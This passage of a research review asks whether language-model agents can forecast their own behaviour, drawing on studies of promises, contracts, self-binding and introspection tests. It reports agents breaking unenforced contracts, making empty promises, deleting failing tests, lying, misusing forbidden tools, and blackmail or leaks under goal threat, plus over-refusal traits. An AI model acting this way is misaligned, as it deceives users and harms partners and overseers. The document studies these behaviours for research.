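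The near-perfect match in the Diner's Dilemma is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because the final prompt repeated the agent's own plan. A test in a separate session would leave the plan out. It would also need a version without announcements, to show how often plans change anyway.

### Promises an agent has no means to keep

An agent that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" is predicting its own behaviour, and the prediction can fail because the agent will have no later session to act in. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise that nothing in the agent's tools or scaffold can carry out. Such a promise is already false when the agent makes it, so anyone who knows how the agent is set up can detect it from a single reply, without waiting to see whether the agent keeps it.

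Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for later action, such as reminding the user to pay the rent or telling them when a software test had finished. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and no information about when they would run. They made empty promises in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have already done something in 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. The larger GPT-6.1 Sol had a failure rate of only 4.4%, mostly because it told users that it couldn't do what they asked.

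The automated checker that judged these replies was too strict. Human readers who disagreed with it often classed a reply as an honest refusal or a question when the checker had classed it as an empty promise. Discounting all such cases still leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5% for the smaller models. The checker also ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, so that model graded its own replies. Replies to requests from a collection of real voice commands failed 26% of the time, compared with 52% for requests that the researchers wrote from templates.

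Part of the problem is missing information. When the prompt explained that the model runs only when the user writes and remembers nothing afterwards, the smaller models' failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. The same kind of explanation made no difference when the models had a tool for scheduling reminders. In that set-up, the models never called the tool for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, not counting replies that were really requests for details such as the time of the reminder.

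Stricter instructions to use the tool or decline didn't reduce these missing calls, and they made the models refuse about 9 percentage points more of the requests they could have fulfilled. Having the checker flag bad replies and the model rewrite them worked better, but the rewrites removed the promise without setting the reminder.

A test of whether an agent will restrict its own later choices should tell the agent whether there will be a later session and what it will remember then. An agent that thinks the current conversation is all there is has no reason to restrict a later choice, so its refusal would be mistaken for naivety.

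### Contracts with and without enforcement

In the earliest of these contract experiments, *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave language model agents commitment devices, which are ways to bind oneself to an action. In simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents used these devices to reach the best joint outcome. The devices helped less in a more complex game about harvesting a shared resource.

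*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying a choice between binding and flexibility. Two copies of a model each try to cross a small board of coloured squares, and must give up a chip of the matching colour for every square they enter. One starts with plenty of red chips and the other with plenty of blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but either can withhold a promised chip when the time comes.

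Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 30B, with GPT-4.1 at 23%. Some of the failures may have been unintentional, because a player who has run out of chips can't pay.

In other versions, the players could first negotiate a contract that the game would enforce. If they didn't agree within eight turns, they played on without one, so refusing was the flexible option. They agreed to a contract 86% of the time on average. With contracts that a program carried out automatically, joint scores rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%. The gains went mainly to players who couldn't reach the goal without help, while those who could did no better than before.

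Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its promises most reliably and accepted contracts least often, at 67%. This makes sense because two copies of a model that can rely on each other have less need of a contract, but one model isn't enough to establish a pattern. Wyse and colleagues also ran each board only once per type of contract for every model except GPT-4.1.

A contract can discourage agents from making other trades they need. Some players kept their contract as an ordinary conversation, which another model interpreted during play. Both players reached the goal on 46% of the boards where each needed the other, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a coded contract. The conversational contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but the players then made fewer of the extra trades they still needed. They often said in their reasoning that the contract already gave them enough.

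In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied contracts that nobody enforces. In their simulation, a customer and a caterer agree on deliveries and payments over 11 weeks. Three models, paired in every combination, reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. To test whether agents comply, Sajja and colleagues then gave the models ready-made contracts and a computer-controlled partner that kept to the terms unless the agent broke them.

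The agents broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. As suppliers, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke it in 16% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Claude Opus 5 in 42%. A program designed to comply broke it in only 3%, because of bad luck with prices and deliveries. Among customers, GPT-5.6 Sol broke it most often, in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Contracts that were easier to fulfil didn't lead to fewer breaches.

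The prompt told the agents only to maximise their own payoff, and a customer loses nothing by skipping a final payment that nobody can enforce. When the prompt prohibited breaches or said that the parties would deal with each other again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The high rates therefore reflect agents pursuing the goal they were given, not a failure of self-control. The agents also hadn't negotiated the contracts they broke, so the experiment doesn't show how well they keep agreements they make themselves.

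No one asked the customer at the start whether it would make the last payment. Adding that question would be an easy way to turn the setup into a test of self-prediction. A customer that privately predicts it will withhold the payment is planning a breach, whereas one that predicts it will pay and then doesn't has either misjudged itself or changed its plan along the way.

Agents in these experiments usually agree to contracts, and many break unenforced ones when doing so benefits them. This does not show that they accept enforcement because they expect to break contracts themselves.

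### Reassuring a partner or preventing a lapse

Suppose the coding agent wants another agent to review its program and offers to review one in return. The coding agent gains 10 points from the review and loses 4 by returning the favour. Both agents know that once the coding agent has its review, it will gain nothing by returning the favour, so the other agent refuses and the coding agent gets 0. If the coding agent can bind itself to return the favour, the other agent accepts and the coding agent gets 6.

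The coding agent gains from binding itself only because doing so changes what the other agent does. Its own preferences are time-consistent, because it prefers to skip the second review both before and after the other agent has done its part. It also correctly predicts that it would skip the review if it weren't bound.

An agent can also bind itself to guard against its own lapses. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) describes a sophisticated agent that constrains its future self because that self may disobey its current plan. Suppose the coding agent sincerely plans to return the review, but at the end of a long session it often approves the other program without reading it. Binding itself to do a proper review would then help it carry out its own plan, even if the other agent never found out about the commitment.

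An experimenter can hide the binding option from the partner to test whether an agent wants to reassure its partner or guard against its own lapses. If the partner will do its review anyway, an agent that only wanted to reassure it should decline, because the agent earns 6 points if bound and 10 if free. An agent worried about its own lapses should still accept. The experimenter can also offer a commitment that looks binding to the partner but isn't. An agent that cares only about reassurance would prefer this to a real commitment. A false public announcement has the same effect if the partner believes it.

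The contract experiments can't show why an agent accepts a contract, because both parties see the contract and it usually binds both of them. The agent may want to bind its partner, earn its partner's trust or prevent its own lapses. Testing a version of the board game in which only one player can bind itself, with and without the other player's knowledge, would show which of these reasons matters.

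Self-binding might prevent some failures that already occur. In the catering simulation, a preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of the suppliers'. A supplier that plans to deliver but miscalculates its orders could benefit from a rule that makes it buy ingredients early. Similarly, if a model tends to promise a reminder but fails to call the tool, its scaffold could hold back the promise until the call has gone through. This would prevent the lapse without requiring anyone to trust the model more.

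## Whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider can

An agent that binds itself to prevent a lapse must first expect the lapse. Suppose the coding agent forecasts that it will delete the failing test in 30 of 100 programs, and it does. The forecast could be accurate for several reasons. The agent may have privileged access to its own workings. It may instead have learned from its training text how often coding agents cut corners, and assumed that it is typical. Or the prompt may have mentioned a tight deadline, which would lead almost any reader to expect more deleted tests.

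| Source of the forecast | What we should see if this is the source |
|---|---|
| Privileged access | The agent predicts itself better than another model trained on the same records of its behaviour. When its behaviour changes, its forecasts change too. |
| General knowledge of how models behave | Asking about "AI agents in general" works as well as asking about "you". The agent's forecasts fit other models as well as they fit the agent. |
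| Cues in the prompt | A simple classifier that sees only the prompt does as well. The forecasts fail when the cues no longer go with the behaviour. |

A model could base most of its forecast about itself on general knowledge and adjust it slightly using information only it can access. Researchers therefore check whether the model's forecast is more accurate than the best one an outsider can make.

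### Training a model to predict its own answers

Binder and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2024, on models that are now old. They asked a model hypothetical questions about its own behavior, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be, or whether it would pick the option that makes more money. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. They then gave it the actual prompt in a separate conversation and compared its response with the prediction.

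Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour to see whether an outsider could learn as much.

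| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the outsider's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama, so general ability can't explain why Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues chose tasks on which models tend to answer differently, which allows an advantage in self-prediction to appear. For GPT-3.5, the weakest model, the advantage was less than one percentage point.

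The self-trained models were also better at forecasting frequencies. For example, if a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" in 70% of runs. In a task of this kind, self-training cut the average gap between forecast and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while cross-training cut it only to 21.3. The training examples gave just one answer per prompt, so the model can't have copied the frequencies from them.

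In another test, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by training it further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions included. On prompts where GPT-4o now answered differently, its forecasts matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. A model reciting memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old answers. Still, its forecasts were wrong about the new answers in almost two thirds of cases.

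Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. If a model is asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount", it would first work out internally that it would say "Fuji", and then report the "u". The researchers didn't test this mechanism directly, but it would explain why the effect disappears on some tasks. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply. A model would have to generate many tokens to determine these, and it can't do that internally in one pass.

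The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would switch its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", a question closer to an agent's lapses. Llama was correct 74.5% of the time after training on its own behaviour, and GPT-4o was correct 76.5% of the time after training on Llama's. Always guessing the same thing would have scored 50%, so both models had learned something.

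### Does being the same network count as self-knowledge?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that, in comparisons of this kind, one model may predict another badly simply because the two learned from different data and have different built-in leanings. The changed-behaviour test partly answers this objection, because the old and new versions of GPT-4o are nearly the same network. But the 2025 paper's own experiment, which asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, found no self-advantage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments matched the probabilities it gave to the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

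Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same or less computation. In their example, a model can correctly report that its temperature setting is high by rereading its own text and noticing that the text is erratic. However, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a different model shown the same prompt and text can work out the temperature just as well.

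Whether the 2024 result meets this standard depends on what the third party may do. Someone who can only study a model's past answers predicts less well than the model does, but someone who can run the model could give it the prompt and look at the second letter, which takes about as much computing as asking for a forecast. Binder and colleagues concede that this would be the easier way to find out. A self-forecast would be far more useful for a coding agent, because running the whole task might take hours of computing, but their models had no success with long responses.

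Later attempts to find the advantage have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* reports training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they behave when a prompt changes. For each model, the other learned to judge the same claims just as well from the same examples. By contrast, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which models needed less training data to explain themselves than to explain another model.

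### Forecasting tendencies instead of single answers

An experimenter who offers an agent a binding option needs to know how often the agent lapses, rather than what it will say to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar tested forecasts of such rates in nine evaluations. They used six small or mid-sized models, plus three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that were each tested with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve subjects.

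The table gives the average correlation between forecast and measured rates when the forecaster saw the exact test questions. The last column uses the average measured behaviour of the other models in place of a forecast.

| What the evaluation measures | Asked about "you" | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring some demographic groups in decisions such as loans | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
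| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Dropping a correct answer when a user disagrees | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Changing an airline booking against the rules | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
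| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die when its goals are under threat | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| **Average** | **0.24** | **0.28** | **0.53** |

Forecasts were slightly better on average when the question asked about agents in general instead of "you", although the difference is within the margin of error. For the forbidden tools, questions that named any particular model almost always drew denials, while the general question still drew graded answers.

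Blandfort and Pawar then tested whether a model's self-forecasts fit its own behaviour better than that of other models, as they should if the model knows itself. The forecasts correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The average of other models' forecasts about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour better than its own forecast did, at 0.35 against 0.24. Some of that lead probably comes from averaging, which cancels out individual errors, but the result still suggests that models have little private knowledge of their own behaviour.

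A record of past behaviour improved forecasts, whether the model itself or an outsider read it. When models saw their own measured rates in other situations, their forecasts correlated with their behaviour at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. Models also did no better with their own record than with another model's.

After accounting for how other models behave, self-forecasts based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20), which is one small sign of something specific to the model. Most of this correlation came from the tests on demographic groups and on disagreeing users. Blandfort and Pawar warn that the model could also have read the questions well in a way the other models happened not to, which wouldn't require self-knowledge.

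These failures are more informative where models behave differently from one another, as they do in the airline tests but hardly at all on the exam questions. However, the airline tests had only seven situations per model, and the forecasters saw just the start of each conversation. The demographic test is stronger evidence because much of the behaviour it measures is specific to the model, and the forecasters saw everything that mattered in its 33 comparisons. Asking about "you" still gave the same correlation as asking about agents in general.

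Larger models didn't show clearly better self-knowledge. On the four tests suitable for comparing them, the correlation between behaviour and forecasts from the exact questions was 0.36 for the larger models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The larger models also predicted the smaller models about as well as they predicted themselves. The data can't rule out a small improvement with size.

Blandfort and Pawar think models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from training text and apply it to themselves. The essay *skepticism about introspection in llms* gives a reason to expect this. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text that others wrote, so an accurate picture of people helps it more than an accurate picture of itself. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, likewise suspects that models' pictures of themselves come more from outside evidence than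 from their own behaviour.

### What training can add

Training can improve self-forecasts, but the improvement seems limited to tasks similar to those the model practised. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the 2024 style of training on four model families, using 30,000 hypothetical questions about single answers. They then tested the models on both single answers and general tendencies. Correlations for tendencies appear before and after training.

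| Model | Always guessing the most common answer | Accuracy on single answers | Tendencies, from a description | Tendencies, from the exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.2% | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B | 42.6% | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.7% | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

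Training raised accuracy on single answers by 9 to 36 percentage points but hardly improved predictions of the model's tendencies. An experimenter who trains a coding agent to predict its next word therefore can't assume that it can also predict how often it deletes tests. The gain on single answers doesn't by itself prove privileged access, because an outsider trained on the same examples might improve as much.

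Training directly on rates has other problems. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the tendency they had practised, but the training also changed that behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed the most, so its predictions after training partly described how it had behaved before. Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On the demographic test, the correlation between Gemma's forecasts and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. The remaining gain of 0.29 might reflect self-knowledge, but it didn't carry over consistently to the other tests.

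Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they label a hypothesis. While a network prepares its next answer, its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) contain information about that answer, so training only has to teach the network to report it. But the network never computes a rate over 100 programs, which exists only in how its weights respond to one program after another. Training can therefore add only a memorised fact about a particular family of situations.

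If this is right, a coding agent might predict its own behavior more accurately when it can work through several sample programs, write down what it would do in each and count the results. Blandfort and Pawar propose a similar test. An outsider who ran the agent on the same samples could make the same count, so a more accurate forecast wouldn't show privileged access.

### Cues that anyone could read

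Singh and colleagues set two conditions for a test of introspection. The test must require privileged access, so a model can't pass it using only cues in the input. It must also require the model to represent something *about* its own internal states, such as that an answer was a guess. Using those states isn't enough, because everything a network does uses them. For example, a model that judges whether a review is positive uses its internal states but doesn't need to represent anything about them.

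Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. In that experiment, a model read sentences about people's actions, some of them unethical, and had to predict labels computed from its own internal activity. It did well, which suggested that it had access to its own states. But simple classifiers trained on the representations of the words before the network had processed them did as well as the model or better. In another version, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to train the tool that computes the correct answers from the model's activity, so that those answers no longer had anything to do with ethics. The answers still came from the model's internal activity, but the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

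A second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, asked models to rate how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted, using three categories. For example, a model trained on the fact that Paris is the capital of France might be given a text in which the capital is Rome. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time when judging the strength of the true belief. A classifier given only the two names, "France" and "Rome" in this example, was right 57% of the time, although its input didn't indicate that there was a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on how common the names are.

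Researchers studying self-forecasts can use a classifier given only the prompt to check for cues that predict what the agent will do, and they can also remove those cues. If an agent usually deletes more tests when the prompt says "urgent", they can pick programs for which it is no more likely to delete a test with that word in the prompt.

Singh and colleagues accept that the 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues meets their first condition, but say it doesn't meet the second, because a model could simulate its own answer without representing anything about itself. This objection matters more for claims about self-awareness than for forecasting, since an agent that predicts that it will delete a test by simulating itself can still give the experimenter an accurate forecast.

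### Testing self-knowledge through choices

A weakness of self-reports is that models have read many human descriptions of looking inward and can imitate them. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, ICLR 2026) avoids self-reports and borrows from research on animals. An animal can't say that it is unsure, but it may decline a hard trial if the experimenter lets it.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming for the highest team score. Beforehand, it sees the teammate's results on a set of practice questions. A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should pass those to the teammate. This resembles accepting a binding option, because the model gives up its own choice when it expects to choose badly.

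Ackerman tested 17 models on science and general knowledge questions, using their earlier answers to establish which questions each model could answer correctly. After he controlled for cues to difficulty, such as the topic, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer, the correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it in the game was at most 0.3. For models whose token probabilities were available, the correlation between their choices in the game and how evenly they had earlier spread probability across the options reached almost 0.5.

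Models often relied at least as much on the cues to difficulty, and nearly 30% of the cues that influenced them did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models passed on questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at answering those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever helped its team beat both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, even with a good teammate. A model may therefore have some sense of its chances but use it poorly, which is also a reason an agent might turn down a binding option it needs.

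The Second Chance Game is closer to self-prediction. The model gets a question it has already answered and a message that its earlier answer was wrong, but it doesn't see that answer. It should choose a different answer, so it has to work out what it would have said. In the control version, the message says only that the earlier response got lost. If the model switches more often when told it was wrong than in the control version, it may have anticipated its own answer.

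Most models switched more often, but even the best achieved only about half the possible increase. Models can also switch in other ways, such as by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise to the decision. Ackerman could test for these in the models that reveal their probabilities. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both sets of questions that none of the alternatives explained. For example, when these models switched, they tended to move to what had been their second choice.

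All of the models Ackerman could check were more likely to switch answers when they had been less certain. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the models recall or simulate their answers as people do, because a person who was sure of having said B should find it easiest to avoid B. A model might instead tend to give its most likely answer even when it can identify that answer as the one to avoid. If so, the failure is partly one of control, and an agent could also fail to avoid a lapse that it has correctly predicted.

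Neither game compares a model directly with an outsider. Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others, so another model might have delegated almost as well on its behalf. The controls for difficulty make this less likely, but Ackerman acknowledges he can't be sure they remove every cue.

### Noticing a thought is not forecasting a choice

Other research changes a model's internal activity and tests whether the model can report the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey added activity patterns representing known concepts to Claude models as they ran. The models sometimes reported that something was there and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, though Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

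An outsider who sees only the text can't detect the added pattern, so a model can succeed at this task only by using internal information. But it might merely notice that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt to be obsessed with a concept but didn't alter its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when they had a separate option to answer that the text was the cause, they couldn't distinguish these trials from ones with a real injection.

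In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research in December and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Outsiders can't run these tests on the most promising models, because only the companies that built them can alter their internal activity. He thinks it is now up to researchers at those companies to show that their models are different.

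Even a perfect result here would provide little evidence about self-forecasts. If a researcher injects the concept "deadline" and the coding agent reports it, the agent has detected activity in the network at that moment. In a separate-session test, the network hasn't yet processed the later task, so there is no decision to detect. The agent would have to simulate the decision or have some stored knowledge of how it usually decides. Lindsey also found that some models use earlier intentions to distinguish their own words from words an experimenter inserted into their responses, but that ability applies to past output.

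Detecting its own current state might help an agent predict itself within a single session, if it has already settled on a plan when the experimenter asks. The experiment by Okcu and colleagues suggests that the period in which this is possible can be short, since the model in their grid typically settled on a direction only about halfway through its reasoning.

### The case for some self-access

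The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Those who think models have some self-access can accept this and still object that sceptics have concluded too much from a few negative results.

Naphade and colleagues conclude that recent leading models have privileged access to how they will respond, without special training for it. Some of Blandfort and Pawar's data also suggests this. In 2024, untrained models predicted single answers no better than someone who always guessed the most common one. Without such training, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash beat that baseline by 14 and 24 percentage points. The test questions may not have been equally hard, and an outsider might have beaten the baseline too, but we can no longer safely assume that models need training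 to predict their own answers.

There is also evidence that models can report how much weight they give to different features when making decisions, which would help them predict their own tendencies. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from general knowledge or the wording of the question. The models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves instead of observing their own decisions, but stored facts would be just as useful for forecasting. An agent that knew how much weight it gives to deadlines could make reasonable forecasts about programs it had never seen.

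Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found a signal that might be even more useful. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, they trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On subjects far from the training data, the models' confidence followed how consistently they gave the same answer, not whether they were right. This is disappointing for getting models to recognise their errors but encouraging for self-forecasts, which have to capture how consistently an agent makes the same choice.

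A model could also have information about itself that never reaches its answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that anything had happened, but its internal activity contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last stages of processing. When the prompt explained how introspection in AI might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

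Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also argue that the model does more than notice something odd, because its responses carried information about which of nine concepts they had injected. This information rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits with the better prompt. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would take about 3.2 bits, so the model was well above chance but far from reliable.

No one has yet found a hidden signal of this kind for a model's tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar propose training a classifier on the internal activity of an open-weight model while it answers, to test whether that activity reveals the model's true rates of behavior. If it does, better prompts or training might get the model to report those rates. If it doesn't, the most practical way to learn how often an agent deletes tests will be to run it repeatedly and count the deletions.

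## Whether self-reported tendencies match later choices

Running an agent hundreds of times and counting its choices is expensive, so many researchers have instead used questionnaires to ask the model how it tends to behave or what it intends to do, then observed what it does. The answers don't show how often an agent will make each choice, but if they correlated with behaviour, experimenters could use them to identify the agents most likely to lapse.

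### Intentions in one conversation and in two

Kocielnik and colleagues gave their intention questionnaire to 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and observed them in four tasks. In a card game, the model decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that some bring losses. In a conformity test, it answers a moral dilemma, reads an opposing opinion and answers again. In an honesty test, it answers factual questions, rates its confidence and later rates it again. The last task is a written version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures bias by how readily someone pairs social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".

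The table shows how strongly the models' answers correlated with their behaviour, and how consistent each was between sessions with the same settings. All figures are averages over the models.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, one conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate sessions | Answers repeat across sessions | Behaviour repeats across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
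| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

People's intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47. Within one conversation, the models came close, averaging 0.40 on the three tasks other than the bias test.

The last column shows why the link survived in some tasks and not in others. In the conformity test, the models described themselves similarly in both sessions, but their behavior in one session was unrelated to their behavior in the other. The questionnaire influenced whether they conformed only while it was in the context. In the bias test, training seems to have fixed the associations so firmly that the models behaved almost identically whatever else the prompt contained. The honesty result falls between these two, and the researchers call that link provisional because they couldn't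 run one of their checks on that task.

In the bias test, the correlation between stated intentions and behaviour is negative, which Kocielnik and colleagues compare to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. There may be a simpler explanation. Each correlation combines two versions of the questionnaire, one about sorting words without bias and one about following first associations, and the researchers reverse the sign of the behaviour score to match the version. A model that always endorses unbiased sorting, always rejects following its first associations, and shows the same bias every time would produce a strongly negative correlation, even though neither its intentions nor its behaviour changed. The result would then mean that the model's stated intention does not match its behaviour, rather than that stronger intentions bring more bias.

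The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-report and choice across sessions, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 when both were in the same conversation to −0.14 when they were in separate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.53 even within one conversation, so it tended to do the opposite of what it had just said.

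Apart from the two versions of the questionnaire, the settings for each model differed only in temperature, random seed and system prompt. Such small changes may produce few lasting differences in behaviour for a questionnaire to detect. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 30 invented characters, which gave the models more distinct identities. The characters made answers more stable across sessions in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But they produced no new links between answers and behaviour in any model, and the average link for honesty weakened from 0.53 to 0.38.

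### Broader questions about personality

Most earlier studies asked about general traits. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models one questionnaire on self-regulation and another on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then observed the models in much the same tasks. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

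However, a model's self-ratings could help predict its choices even if the model doesn't resemble people. For example, it might consistently give in to others less often when it rates itself as more agreeable. Chance alone would make about 5% of the links significant at the usual threshold, so the 24% that were significant may include some real links that differ from one model to another. Among individual models, only Qwen3 235B matched the direction of the links found in people clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

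In the same study, Han and colleagues tested whether telling models to adopt a personality changes their behaviour. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable, but they gave in to opposing opinions about as often as before.

One objection to such studies is that researchers devised the Big Five for people, and models may differ from one another in other ways. To address this, Contreras used 300 questions about behavior typical of models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. He asked 25 models from 17 developers each question 30 times. The answers formed five stable groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same five qualities.

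The models' self-descriptions barely matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, which people rated most reliably, where the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40, though that estimate is uncertain. Models' descriptions of their own verbosity hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12), but predicted somewhat better how often they offered extra help (0.35). Models that called themselves verbose may therefore have been describing unrequested additions more than length.

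Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. The self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. This result rests on a single statistical test that was barely significant. If it holds up, an experimenter who uses a language model to judge an agent's behaviour could conclude that the agent knows itself well when people reading the same replies would disagree.

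### Matching the question to the situation

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tried to connect questions and behaviour more closely by deriving the test situations from the questions. They rewrote 155 questionnaire statements as general advice, such as to think before acting. From these they produced 2,262 requests for advice, each with one course of action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their work schedule or savings. Grok 4 advised booking immediately, while everyone asked preferred to wait.

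The researchers sampled 20 replies per situation from each of 25 models and used another model to identify which action each reply recommended. They compared these recommendations with the models' self-ratings only for situations on which people were divided, because a clearly right answer could override a model's usual tendency. Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

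That contrast alone isn't decisive, since the middle of a rating scale needn't correspond to half of a particular set of situations. Making the impulsive options more attractive could make almost any adviser look impulsive. The rankings are more informative because they don't depend on where the midpoint lies. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it, and individual models often didn't follow the statements they agreed with most. For some traits, the relationship was negative. The situations also tested the advice a model gives when it must pick a side, which could differ from what it would do as an agent.

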